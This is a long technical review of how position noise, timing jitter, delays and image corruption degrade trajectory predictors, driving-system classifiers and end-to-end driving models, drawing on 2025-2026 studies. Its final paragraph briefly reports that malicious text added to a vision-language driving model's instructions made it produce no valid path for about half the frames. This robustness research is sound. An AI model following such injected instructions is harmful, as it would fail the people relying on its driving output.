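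A predictor has 50 readings to work with, and it can reduce the error by combining them. If a car holds a constant speed and the software fits a straight line through *n* positions, the speed error is

speed error = (σ / Δt) √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Readings used | Time covered | Speed error with 0.2 m noise | Path error after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s | 17 m |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 0.22 m/s | 1.3 m |
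| 50 | 4.9 s | 0.02 m/s | 0.1 m |

The improvement is smaller when the car changes speed. If a car has been braking at 4 m/s² for a second, a line fitted to the last ten readings gives the speed it had 0.45 s ago, which is 1.8 m/s higher than its current speed.

On clean tracks, the last two positions are enough to calculate speed accurately. Training on such tracks therefore does little to teach a network to average over more positions, which may explain why small position errors can make its predicted paths much worse after training.

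*MoCAR* smooths recorded positions before prediction by fitting short polynomial curves to them, keeping each smoothed point within 0.25 m of the original. It uses the smoothed positions only to calculate speed and heading. It also adds random noise to the positions during training, which improved the model's accuracy when it was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Argoverse 1.

### How timing errors change a track

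Timing jitter can cause the same speed error as position noise. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 0.2 m in 10 ms. If the capture times vary by 10 ms but the predictor treats the readings as evenly spaced, the speed between successive readings is again off by about 2.8 m/s. But jitter shifts a car's recorded position only along its path, so it doesn't affect the heading on a straight road, and it has no effect on parked cars.

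A constant time offset shifts the whole track but preserves the distance between readings, so the speed remains correct. The table compares the faults for a car traveling at a steady 20 m/s on a straight road.

| Fault | Position error | Speed error between readings | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise of 0.2 m | 0.2 m in each direction | 2.8 m/s | 8° |
| Timing jitter of 10 ms | 0.2 m along the road | 2.8 m/s | None |
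| Constant delay of 100 ms | 2 m along the road | None | None |
| One reading repeated | 2 m, once | 20 m/s too low, then 20 m/s too high | Undefined for one step |

Even a constant delay can make the prediction wrong. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, a delay of 100 ms keeps the whole predicted path 2 m behind the car, which is already the miss threshold on Argoverse 2. If the car is braking at 6 m/s², its recorded speed is also 0.6 m/s too high.

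### Five predictors with noisy tracks

Argoverse 2's tracks are cleaner and more complete than those available to a single car. Its creators processed the recordings afterwards and combined data from several vehicles, so the dataset includes objects up to 250 m away. Salehi and colleagues therefore simulated which objects the car could have detected itself. The simulated car never detects an object hidden behind another. It always detects an unobstructed object within 90 m and never detects one beyond 140 m, with the probability falling linearly between those distances.

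They then added two kinds of Gaussian noise:

- Sensing noise affects the position, speed and heading of objects that the car detects. Its standard deviation is 0.001 times the distance, so an object 50 m away has errors of about 5 cm, 0.05 m/s and 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees).
- V2X noise affects only the position of objects that other vehicles or roadside units report. It represents the sender's error in estimating its own location, with a standard deviation of up to 2 m in the main test.

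The group assumed ideal V2X timing, with no delay or lost messages. The results therefore don't include the effects of late shared data.

The next table shows results for DeMo++, which the group ran with its published weights. The top path is the one with the highest confidence. Every row with V2X noise also includes sensing noise.

| Noise | minADE, six paths | minFDE, six paths | Miss rate, six paths | Average error, top path | Final error, top path |
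|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% | 1.50 m | 3.70 m |
| Sensing only | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% | 1.77 m | 4.20 m |
| V2X, 0.1 m | 0.95 m | 1.48 m | 17% | 1.91 m | 4.43 m |
| V2X, 0.5 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 2.64 m | 5.50 m |
| V2X, 1.0 m | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 3.54 m | 6.90 m |
| V2X, 2.0 m | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 4.79 m | 9.03 m |

Salehi and colleagues describe the models as relatively robust to sensing noise. That seems generous for DeMo++, because sensing noise alone raised its minADE by 41% and its miss rate by a third. Heading noise may explain much of this, since a heading error of 0.05 radians over a 60 m path would shift the endpoint 3 m to one side.

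The top path also shows signs of wrong speeds or headings. With sensing noise alone, its final error rose by 0.50 m and its average error by 0.27 m. A wrong speed or heading would raise the final error by about twice as much as the average, because the error grows along the path, whereas noise that only displaced the start of the path would raise both about equally. For the best of six paths, the final and average errors rose by almost the same amount, 0.27 m and 0.25 m, probably because the metric uses the path with the best endpoint, which favours one whose speed and direction happen to be right.

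At the highest noise level, minFDE rose more than minADE in metres. minADE rose more in relative terms, fourfold against threefold, because its clean value is smaller. The group infers from these relative increases that noise affects a path's overall shape more than its endpoint.

When V2X noise was 2 m, minFDE rose by 37% and minADE by 52% even for objects that the car could see for more than 90% of their history. Salehi and colleagues attribute these increases to the few readings that came through V2X. But sensing noise alone raised the two errors by 24% and 41% across all objects, so it may account for much of the increase. Errors rose most steeply for objects that the car could see for less than 10% of their history.

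*Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026), the group's first and shorter study, tested only DeMo++ and gave the car's sensors a range of up to 200 m. At 2 m of V2X noise, minADE was 2.37 m, only 0.09 m lower than in the later study, where the range was 140 m. The longer range therefore helped very little, perhaps because many of the objects that depend on V2X are hidden behind others.

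### Which predictors lose the most accuracy?

All five models in the later study are transformers, but they produce paths in different ways. DeMo separates a road user's general direction from its detailed motion, and DeMo++ adds a refinement step. QCNet also proposes paths, then refines them. SIMPL predicts smooth curves for all road users at once. Forecast-MAE first learns to fill in missing parts of tracks and maps, then to predict paths.

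Forecast-MAE had the largest errors under noise, so training it to fill gaps evidently did not prepare it for incorrect readings. SIMPL's minFDE reached about 5 m at the highest noise level in the main test, while DeMo++ and QCNet stayed below 4 m. DeMo++ also had a clearly lower miss rate than QCNet, so Salehi and colleagues consider it the most robust of the five models. Across the models, errors increased by up to six times.

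The group reports that models that rank lower on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard are more sensitive to noise. The pattern isn't consistent, because SIMPL ranked 134th but did better than Forecast-MAE, which ranked 80th. Five models are also too few to establish such a relationship.

In one example scene, QCNet and SIMPL predicted widely spread paths, some of which left the road. The other three models predicted paths that were close together and went in roughly the right direction. One of those three, Forecast-MAE, had the largest errors overall, so closely grouped paths are not necessarily accurate.

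### Noise and lane changes

Noise can also make a predictor misjudge what a driver is about to do. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) presents DSiGAT, a model that predicts whether each vehicle on a motorway will stay in its lane or move left or right, then uses that prediction to guide the predicted path.

Gaussian noise was added to speeds, accelerations, displacements and the gaps between vehicles. A noise level of 0.5 means 0.5 m for a gap and 0.5 m/s for a speed. The table shows the results on the I-80 motorway dataset as percentages.

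| Noise level | Accuracy | F1, lane keeping | F1, left change | F1, right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
| 0.1 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.3 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| 0.5 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Noise reduced prediction accuracy more for lane changes than for lane keeping because predicting a lane change depends on detecting small sideways movements. A car that moves 3.5 m sideways in 5 s has an average sideways speed of 0.7 m/s, so noise of 0.5 m/s can nearly hide it. The same noise hardly matters for a forward speed of 25 m/s.

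Asamoah and colleagues changed all these inputs together, so the test can't show which one did the most harm. They also added noise to each input independently, so a vehicle's displacement and speed could contradict each other. They did not measure how noise affected DSiGAT's predicted paths, but a wrong lane-change decision could send the path into the wrong lane.

### Retraining against Kalman filtering

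Salehi and colleagues tested two fixes on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the least and most sensitive of their five models. For the first, they retrained both models on tracks with sensing noise and a random level of V2X noise between 0.1 and 2 m, without changing the architectures or training settings. For the second, they kept the original models and passed each target's track through a Kalman filter.

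This filter predicts each new position by assuming constant velocity, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new reading. The size of this correction depends on two settings: the expected error in the readings and the expected departure from constant velocity.

The table gives the approximate results. The middle columns compare the errors with those of the original models on clean data.

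| Model and repair | Error increase at 2 m noise | Error increase at 5 m noise | minFDE at 5 m noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo++, Kalman filter | 2.5 times | 3 times | 3.0 m |
| DeMo++, retrained | Below 1.2 times | Below 1.5 times | 1.5 m |
| Forecast-MAE, Kalman filter | 4 times | 8 times | 9.8 m |
| Forecast-MAE, retrained | Below 1.2 times | Below 1.5 times | 1.8 m |

Retraining helped even with 5 m of noise, well beyond the noise in the training data, and nearly closed the gap between the two models. At that level, the retrained Forecast-MAE was about as accurate as the original DeMo++ was with 0.5 m of noise. For these two models, the training data affected accuracy more than the architecture did.

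The comparison is less favourable to filtering than it could have been. The group tried several filter settings but reports one fixed choice, which assumes 0.3 m of position noise even when the actual noise is 5 m. If *K* is the share of the distance that the filter moves towards each new position, it leaves approximately this much independent noise:

remaining noise ≈ σ √(K / (2 − K))

With the group's settings and a reading every 0.1 s, *K* is about 0.52. The filter would then leave about 60% of the noise, or 3 m out of 5 m. If the filter assumed 5 m of position noise and its other settings stayed the same, *K* would fall to about 0.05 and the remaining noise to about 0.8 m. A better-tuned filter might therefore have removed much more of the noise, although it would also respond more slowly to braking and turning.

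The predictors that received the filtered tracks had also never been trained on such tracks. A fairer comparison would retrain them on the filter's output so that they could adapt to the errors that remain. *ObsBridge* (2026) describes this kind of training for a predictor that uses a first-person camera view. Training starts with clean histories and gradually replaces them with histories recovered from noisy observations.

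The filter also cleaned only the target's track. In the group's earlier tests, surrounding road users had noisy tracks too, and the noise in those tracks would still reach the predictor.

Salehi and colleagues suggest that separate denoising modules may be unnecessary because retraining succeeds. Their results are good evidence against one fixed Kalman filter, but their suggestion would also cover learned denoising methods, which they did not test.

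In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins (2026) gives the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each reading is, so it can rely less on a poor reading without a filter having to correct it first. This would suit mixed onboard and V2X data, because the noise can change abruptly when an object disappears behind a lorry.

### Would retraining work with real positioning errors?

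The effect of track errors on predicted paths depends on how quickly the errors change. Salehi and colleagues say they add sensing noise at each time step. They describe V2X noise only as zero-mean Gaussian and don't mention any correlation between successive errors. Their results also suggest that the errors are independent. If every position in a track had the same 5 m error, a network couldn't detect it by comparing readings, though the lane map might help. Yet the retrained DeMo++ had a minFDE of only 1.5 m, averaged over all targets.

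Satellite-positioning errors usually change slowly, because they arise partly from the atmosphere and from errors in the satellites' assumed orbits. Two readings 0.1 s apart therefore share most of their error. If ρ is the correlation between successive errors, the speed error becomes

speed error = σ √(2(1 − ρ)) / Δt

| Correlation between successive errors | Speed error with 2 m noise |
|---|---|
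| 0 (independent) | 28 m/s |
| 0.9 | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.99 | 2.8 m/s |
| 0.999 | 0.9 m/s |

With independent noise of 2 m, a parked car would seem to jump about at motorway speed. An ordinary tracker would reject or smooth most of those jumps, so the original models might do better with real positioning errors than they did in this test.

Retrained models might do worse if all the readings in a track share the same error. Averaging 50 independent readings, after allowing for the car's movement, reduces 2 m of noise to about 0.3 m, but it does not reduce a 2 m error that all 50 share. If that error is sideways, a car in the centre of a 3.5 m lane would be recorded in the next lane, and the predictor might then follow the wrong lane.

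The simulated V2X noise also left speed and heading unchanged, so a retrained network could learn to rely on these correct values whenever the positions jump. In practice, those values would contain errors too, because another vehicle would have to estimate an object's speed and heading with its own sensors.

### Does retraining reduce clean accuracy?

Salehi and colleagues compare the retrained models with the original models' clean scores, but they report results for the retrained models only on tracks with at least sensing noise. With up to 2 m of V2X noise, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 1.2 times the original clean values. Retraining could therefore have raised errors on clean tracks by up to about 20%, or not at all.

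Retraining seems to help when the noise is small. With sensing noise alone, the original DeMo++ had a minADE 1.4 times its clean value, while the retrained model stayed below about 1.2 times. This comparison matters more for driving than the clean score, because a car on the road never receives perfectly clean tracks. The clean score would still show whether retraining makes the model less sensitive to small, real movements, such as the start of a lane change.

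Prutsch and colleagues did measure whether similar training for short tracks makes predictions from full tracks less accurate. They trained SHARP to predict both with and without information from earlier in the track. This reduced minFDE from 2.55 to 1.48 m when only 1 s of history was available, and raised it only from 1.19 to 1.20 m with the full 5 s.

### Late, missing and irregular readings

*Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) tests delays of 0 to 500 ms in the tracks that vehicles receive from roadside equipment at traffic lights, and reports strong robustness. A fixed delay would leave the speeds in a track intact, so robustness to it would be little evidence of robustness to jitter. The paper also removes random parts of the track history and finds that predicting several road users together loses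 less accuracy than predicting one at a time.

The predictor also adds a delay. On a consumer graphics card, Prutsch and colleagues measured 57 ms for SHARP to predict the paths of 64 road users, 88 ms for DeMo and 1,092 ms for QCNet. A car travelling at 20 m/s would cover about 22 m before QCNet's result was ready. Software that knows the delay can discard the part of each path that is already in the past, but the rest is still based on data more than a second old. QCNet's relatively good tolerance of noise would therefore help little in such a busy scene.

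*ObsBridge* notes that researchers have mostly studied imperfect histories by varying their length. Prutsch and colleagues found that cutting the history from 5 s to 1 s raised DeMo's minFDE from 1.19 to 1.97 m and SHARP's from 1.20 to 1.48 m. They also corrupted the links SHARP uses to match objects from one second to the next. Randomising 80% of these links raised minFDE only from 1.19 to 1.23 m, but the test was mild because the track within each one-second window stayed correct. Real trackers make other errors too, and *HiMAP* (2026) points out that Argoverse 2 leaderboard entries assume perfect tracking.

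Other work changes how often a model receives readings. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) compares learned and kinematic predictors when they receive fewer observations per second. *Temporal Sampling Frequency Matters* (2026) varies the frame rate for models that predict the car's own path directly from camera images. When timestamps are irregular or frames are missing, it keeps only samples that meet the usual input requirements, so it doesn't test the effect of irregular timing.

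A lower but regular sampling rate also has a different effect from jitter. Position noise of 0.2 m gives a speed error between successive readings of 0.6 m/s at two readings a second, compared with 2.8 m/s at ten readings a second. At the lower rate, the predictor has fewer readings to average, but each pair covers a longer distance.

No published test appears to add random timing errors to the individual readings in a track. Such a test would be easy to build from Argoverse 2, whose tracks are smooth enough to interpolate. Researchers could interpolate each position at a time a few milliseconds too early or too late, then give the positions to the predictor as if they were exactly 0.1 s apart.

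## Do transformers or recurrent networks cope better with noisy vehicle signals?

A transformer does slightly better than two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, when vehicle signals are faulty, but the type of fault matters much more than the type of network. Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification*, tested all three on the same speed, steering and brake signals. Under the strongest version of each fault, the best and worst networks differed by at most 0.03 in macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1. For each network, macro-F1 differed by at least 0.45 between the least and most harmful faults.

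These networks identify which driving system, if any, is controlling the car, rather than detecting objects or predicting paths. All the trajectory predictors that Salehi and colleagues tested under noise were transformers, so those results can't show how recurrent networks compare.

### How the networks carry information through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, that summarises what it has read so far. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates each number *h* in its state as follows:

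h_t = z h_{t−1} + (1 − z) g

Here *g* is a candidate value that the network calculates from the current reading and the previous state. The gate *z*, which the network recalculates at every step, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state to keep. If *z* stayed at 0.8, a false reading that changed *g* by 1 would change *h* by 0.2 at first and by only about 0.02 ten steps later, ignoring any effect on later candidates.

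Long short-term memory (LSTM), an older design, stores its memory in a separate value *c*:

c_t = f c_{t−1} + i g, h_t = o tanh(c_t)

The forget gate *f* controls how much old memory the network keeps, the input gate *i* controls how much new information it adds, and the output gate *o* controls how much of the memory it uses at this step. An LSTM sets the first two amounts separately, while a GRU must discard some of its old state to take in new information.

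A transformer encoder reads the whole window at once. For each step *t*, it takes a weighted average of features *v* from every step *s* in the window:

output_t = Σ_s a_ts v_s

The network calculates the weights *a* from the contents of the two steps, so a reading from 30 steps ago can count as much as the latest one. A weighted average ignores order, so the network also adds a positional encoding to each step.

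All three designs can average out independent noise. Equal weights over 32 steps would reduce it by a factor of about 5.7, and a GRU with *z* fixed at 0.8 by a factor of 3, because the GRU gives recent steps more weight. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) found this difference in trained networks outside driving, where an LSTM depended most on the latest readings and a transformer's sensitivity was spread more evenly over the window.

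### Identifying the active driving system

Shrestha and Papadopoulos want to use a car's behaviour to check which system is driving, because the car's own software could report this wrongly. Their networks classify the driving as manual or as one of three driver-assistance systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, or Openpilot, which owners can add to many cars.

The data contain over 3.4 million labelled samples. Each sample has six continuous signals (speed, acceleration, accelerator pedal, yaw rate, steering angle and steering rate) and five on/off signals (standstill, brake pedal, brake lights and the two indicators). Yaw rate is how fast the car is turning. The networks receive windows of 32 steps and classify each window from their output at the last step.

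On clean data, macro-F1 was 0.92 for the GRU, 0.90 for the LSTM and 0.93 for the transformer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The transformer scored 0.98 on Super Cruise but 0.86 on manual driving. All three networks misclassified 20% to 24% of manual windows, mostly as Openpilot or Autopilot.

The transformer was also much larger. Its six layers represented each step with 256 numbers, so it had about 1.6 million attention weights alone. The entire GRU, with six layers of 64 numbers, had about 140,000 parameters, and the LSTM had about 190,000. The transformer's small lead could therefore come from its size rather than from how it handles time.

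### Six faults at five severities

Shrestha and Papadopoulos corrupted the signals in six ways:

- **Noise with drift** adds a random error at each step and an offset that slowly grows.
- **Correlated noise** disturbs related signals together, such as steering angle and yaw rate.
- **Timing jitter** moves continuous signals forwards or backwards in time, to imitate messages that arrive one or two steps late.
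- **Stuck or flipped events** freeze an on/off signal or briefly reverse it.
- **Delayed events** make on/off signals change too late.
- **Contradictory events** create implausible pairs, such as a pressed brake pedal with the brake lights off.

The table shows macro-F1 at the lowest and highest of five severity levels.

| Fault | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with drift | 0.856 → 0.805 | 0.855 → 0.810 | 0.865 → 0.820 |
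| Correlated noise | 0.797 → 0.780 | 0.797 → 0.781 | 0.800 → 0.784 |
| Timing jitter | 0.497 → 0.437 | 0.502 → 0.431 | 0.527 → 0.461 |
| Stuck or flipped events | 0.901 → 0.869 | 0.891 → 0.854 | 0.904 → 0.870 |
| Delayed events | about 0.883 | 0.869–0.871 | 0.878–0.880 |
| Contradictory events | 0.910 → 0.906 | 0.902 → 0.898 | 0.914 → 0.912 |

The transformer had the highest score under every fault except delayed events, where the GRU was slightly ahead. Its largest lead was under timing jitter, but it still lost about half of its clean score there. (The paper's abstract gives 0.44 to 0.50 for jitter without naming a severity level. The scores in the table come from its results section.)

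These scores probably come from networks trained on the same faults. The group trained a second set of networks with a fault in 85% of the batches, at the three lowest severities. This set scored 0.904 to 0.916 on clean data, and the scores under the mildest contradictory events are only slightly lower, at 0.902 to 0.914. The transformer trained only on clean data scored 0.93 on clean data. The table therefore probably shows how well networks handle faults they were trained on, and networks trained only on clean data might do worse.

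Relative to the second set's clean scores, the lowest level of jitter caused about 85% as much loss as the highest level. Every level was therefore strong enough to cause a collapse, so we can't tell from this test how large a shift the networks would tolerate. The paper doesn't give the time between steps, so we can't convert the shifts into milliseconds.

### Why delayed events do little harm

On/off signals change rarely, so a delay makes few of their values wrong. If the brake lights come on two steps late, the signal is wrong for 2 of the window's 32 steps. In a window where the signal never changes, a delay has no effect. Such windows should be common in the Super Cruise class, because Argonne National Laboratory's *Cadillac CT6 Super Cruise On-road Data* consists mostly of motorway driving. On/off signals also repeat information that the networks get elsewhere, since a braking car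 slows down whether or not the brake-light signal is correct.

Continuous signals change at almost every step. When a car enters a bend, the steering angle changes first and the yaw rate follows shortly after. Shifting one signal in time relative to the other changes that delay throughout the window, and the delay may help distinguish one driving system from another.

The type of network makes little difference because averaging over time doesn't remove this error. The paper describes the shift as applying to a whole sequence, so it is more like a time offset that varies between windows than jitter between readings, and all 32 steps would share the same error. Each network also combines the 11 signals within a step before relating it to other steps, so none has a built-in way to realign the signals.

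Even so, such a large drop is surprising, because a car's speed barely changes in one or two steps and, if the group chose equally among its five families of faults, about one training batch in six contained jitter. A score near 0.5 on a fault from training suggests that the shift removed information the networks needed, or that the shifts in training and testing differed. The paper also doesn't explain how it fills the gap that a shift leaves at the edge of a window. Filling it with zeros, or with values from the opposite edge, would create a sudden jump that a real delay wouldn't produce.

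### Do the networks recognise the driving system or the car?

Each driving system in this study was recorded on different cars with different equipment. The Super Cruise data come from one 2019 Cadillac CT6, and the Autopilot data come from a 2020 Tesla Model 3 (Duoba and Baby, *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot On-road Data*, 2025). The Openpilot data come from comma2k19, which was logged on a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4 (*A Commute in Data*, 2018). A network could therefore score well by recognising a Tesla without learning how Autopilot drives.

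The transformer labelled only 50 of about 127,000 Openpilot windows as Autopilot and one as Super Cruise, yet it labelled almost 27,000 manual windows as Openpilot or Autopilot. A network that recognised cars would make these mistakes if the manual driving took place in the same cars as the automated driving. Shrestha and Papadopoulos prefer another explanation, that human drivers and driver-assistance systems may behave alike on a steady road.

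Vehicle signals can reveal which model of car produced them or how they were recorded. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, collected recordings from 465 drivers and 115 vehicle models. A simple classifier identified the vehicle model from steering-wheel angle 2.3 times as often as chance, but did no better than chance from the curvature of the car's path, which doesn't depend on the steering ratio. In an early version of the data, a classifier could also tell which of two log formats a recording came from, with an AUROC of 0.607. Decoding every recording from the same format reduced this to 0.500, which is chance level.

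A network can also be much less accurate on vehicles other than the one it was trained on. In *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles through Input Selection*, Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU to estimate a compact car's sideways speed from its internal signals. Its average error was 0.027 m/s on that car, 0.244 m/s on an SUV and 0.499 m/s on a van. The vehicles differ in sensor delays, message delays and sampling rates as well as in mass and wheelbase. The van's test drives also included higher sideways speeds than the training data, so the change of vehicle may not explain all of the van's higher error.

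Differences in signal delay could help explain the collapse under jitter. If the Tesla's steering signal reached the log slightly later than its yaw rate, and the Cadillac's slightly earlier, a network could use that difference to tell the cars apart. A random shift would remove this clue while barely changing the driving behaviour. The result would then mainly reflect the recording equipment, and a network trained to recognise driving systems across many cars might tolerate timing errors much better.

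Researchers could check this by training a network to identify the car from manual driving alone. If it succeeded without jitter but failed with it, recording delays would be a likely cause. They could also train on Openpilot in the Civic and test on Openpilot in the RAV4.

### How the data split affects the scores

Shrestha and Papadopoulos used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same class proportions in each part. They don't mention keeping each drive within one part. Their results imply just over 500,000 test windows, or about 15% of the 3.4 million samples. If a sample is one time step, a new window ends at almost every step, and neighbouring windows share 31 of their 32 steps.

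*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the general formula. For windows of *L* steps that start *s* steps apart,

shared fraction = (L − s) / L

With *L* = 32 and *s* = 1, consecutive windows overlap by 97%. If the group assigned windows to the three parts at random, about 91% of test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training data. A network could then score well partly by memorising almost identical training windows.

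Such a split can greatly inflate accuracy. In *TEMPEST*, Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) trained four neural networks to identify ten drivers from recordings made in a Kia. With a random split, all four were more than 99% accurate. With whole drives held out for testing, accuracy fell to between 17% and 66%. The random split also hid differences between the networks, whose accuracies were less than half a percentage point apart on random windows but up to 45 points apart on a held-out drive.

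The clean scores of the GRU, LSTM and transformer could therefore be much higher than they would be on a new drive, and their order could change. The group used one fixed seed for the split and reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the scores vary by chance. In *DriveDNA*, scores for the same transformer typically varied by 0.002 to 0.008 AUROC between three training runs. AUROC is a different measure, but this variation is a reason for caution about the transformer's lead of 0.01 on clean data. Random variation in training is very unlikely to explain the drop of 0.4 under jitter in all three networks.

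### Earlier and related tests

Girma, Yan and Homaifar (2019) ran the best-known earlier noise test in *Driver Identification Based on Vehicle Telematics Data using LSTM-Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and three models without memory (a random forest, a decision tree and a fully connected network) to identify drivers. They added Gaussian noise to the test data, with a standard deviation of up to twice that of the signal. In a separate test, they raised some readings by up to 65%. The LSTM's accuracy stayed above 88%, while that of the other models fell below 40%.

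Girma and colleagues' comparison favoured the LSTM, because it received 16 consecutive readings and the other models received only one. Averaging 16 readings reduces independent noise to a quarter, so the LSTM could have won because it had more data. Giving the random forest an average over the same 16 readings would have been a fairer test. The comparison didn't include a GRU or a transformer, and it didn't test timing errors. Girma and colleagues divided the data before cutting it into windows, which limits the overlap between training and test windows, but they don't report holding out whole drives. One of their datasets appears to be the Kia recordings that Musgrove and colleagues used.

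Comparisons of recurrent networks and transformers on driving signals have mostly used clean data. Shrestha and Papadopoulos cite a 2024 study by Guo and Hansen in which a transformer classified normal, aggressive and drowsy driving better than an LSTM or a GRU, with fewer than 10,000 samples. They note that such earlier studies lack robustness tests. No other published study appears to compare the two types of model on the same driving signals with added time shifts.

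There is some evidence on individual networks. When Wang, Li and Zhou removed either the steering or the pedal signals from a trained transformer's input, its AUROC for recognising drivers fell by about 0.06. Removing any other group of signals lowered it by at most 0.013. Schäfke and colleagues trained their GRU with a random delay of up to 3 ms in each signal, but this did not improve its accuracy on the SUV or the van. Their signals arrive every 20 ms, so the delays were at most 15% of a step, far smaller than the one or two steps that Shrestha and Papadopoulos simulate. Schäfke and colleagues also didn't test the GRU on delayed signals, so this kind of training could still protect a network against delays in the car it was trained on.

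## Do sensor errors change what the car does?

Severe camera noise and long delays make simulated cars crash more often. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested five driving models on ten simulated routes each. The cars collided in 18 of 50 runs with clean camera images and in 33 of 50 with heavy pixel noise. Most robustness studies compare planned paths with recorded ones instead of simulating driving, and the average difference can stay small even when noise changes most of the planned paths.

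### Why detection scores don't predict driving

The detection score mAP gives every object of a class the same weight. A detector that misses twenty parked cars behind the vehicle scores lower, but the vehicle can still drive the same path. Missing one pedestrian in the vehicle's lane hardly changes the score but can cause a crash. The detector CMT lost 41% of its nuScenes detection score (NDS) when LiDAR scans were half a second late, but that figure doesn't show how often a car using CMT would crash.

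The same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on the distance to an obstacle. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop. If late data delay the detection of a stationary lorry by 0.5 s, the car travels another 7.5 m before braking. It still stops in time if the lorry is 40 m away when the delay begins, but hits the lorry at about 4 m/s if that distance is 25 m.

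Small sideways errors can also affect how the car drives. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side. If a detector places that car 1.2 m too far to the left, its box extends 0.35 m into the next lane, and an automated car in that lane may brake for it. The box would still count as correct at two of the four distance thresholds in the nuScenes benchmark. In simulations by Shahriar and colleagues, mistimed sensor data led to collisions and to phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

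### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Most models in this section are end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns sensor data into a planned path for the car. An open-loop test runs such a model on a recorded drive. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user at its recorded position. The recorded car never follows the planned path, so each new plan starts from where the human driver had steered.

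In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, and its decisions determine what the sensors record next. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the model plans a path 1 degree too far to the left. An open-loop test records sideways errors of 0.26, 0.52 and 0.79 m after 1, 2 and 3 s, then starts again from the correct position. In a closed-loop test, the model may correct the drift. If it doesn't, the car crosses the lane marking after about 3 s.

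Path error also ignores the direction of a mistake. A car that brakes early and stops 2 m short of the human driver's position gets a worse score than one that ends up 0.9 m to the side, touching another vehicle.

Closed-loop tests are also limited when the simulated traffic can't fully react to the car. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, acknowledges this limitation in its own simulation. If a following driver can't brake, for example, the simulation may produce a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

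### Path error and collisions under sensor corruption

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi et al., 2025) compares two conventional end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, with vision-language models, which take images and text and write the planned path as text. The open-loop test uses 5,689 nuScenes frames with six corruptions (darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur), each at three severity levels. The table averages the results over the six corruptions.

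| Model | Path error, clean | Path error, corrupted | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.94 m | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.86 m | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM (language) | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA (language) | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only (language) | 0.43 m | 0.56 m | 0.18% | 0.25% |
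| RoboDriveVLM, with LiDAR and radar (language) | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that under sensor corruption, UniAD and VAD keep low path errors but become much less safe, while the language models are steadier. The collision results fit this conclusion better than the path errors do. UniAD's collision rate rose fivefold on average, but its average path error also rose by 42%, and under motion blur it reached 1.18 m, higher than any language model's under any sensor corruption.

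The paper also reports that collision rates reached 908% of their clean value in extreme weather, but that figure is UniAD's result under motion blur, where its collision rate rose from 0.13% to 1.18%. The clean rate corresponds to about seven frames, so a few more collisions on clean data would have made the ratio much smaller.

Corruption barely changed OpenEMMA's collision rate, but that doesn't mean the model is safe. The rate was already 0.58% on clean data, and under corruption it was still slightly higher than VAD's. OpenEMMA receives a single image and five seconds of the car's own speed and path curvature. The corruptions didn't alter this motion history, so OpenEMMA may have been steady because it depended little on the image. Its path error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 m under all six corruptions, which supports this explanation.

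The group that ran the comparison also built RoboDriveVLM, its most accurate model. The full version of RoboDriveVLM uses LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, while UniAD and VAD use only cameras, so the camera-only version gives a fairer comparison with them. The group had to rebuild DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their papers, and the originals might perform differently.

Open-loop scores can also leave out a language model's worst failures. When Liao and colleagues added malicious text to RoboDriveVLM's instructions, the model produced no valid path for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its collision rate on the remaining frames was 0.10%, lower than on clean data. To account for invalid outputs, they multiply the ratio of the corrupted collision rate to the clean one by 1 plus the share of outputs that are invalid. This penalty can at most double the ratio, even for a model that fails on almost every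 frame.

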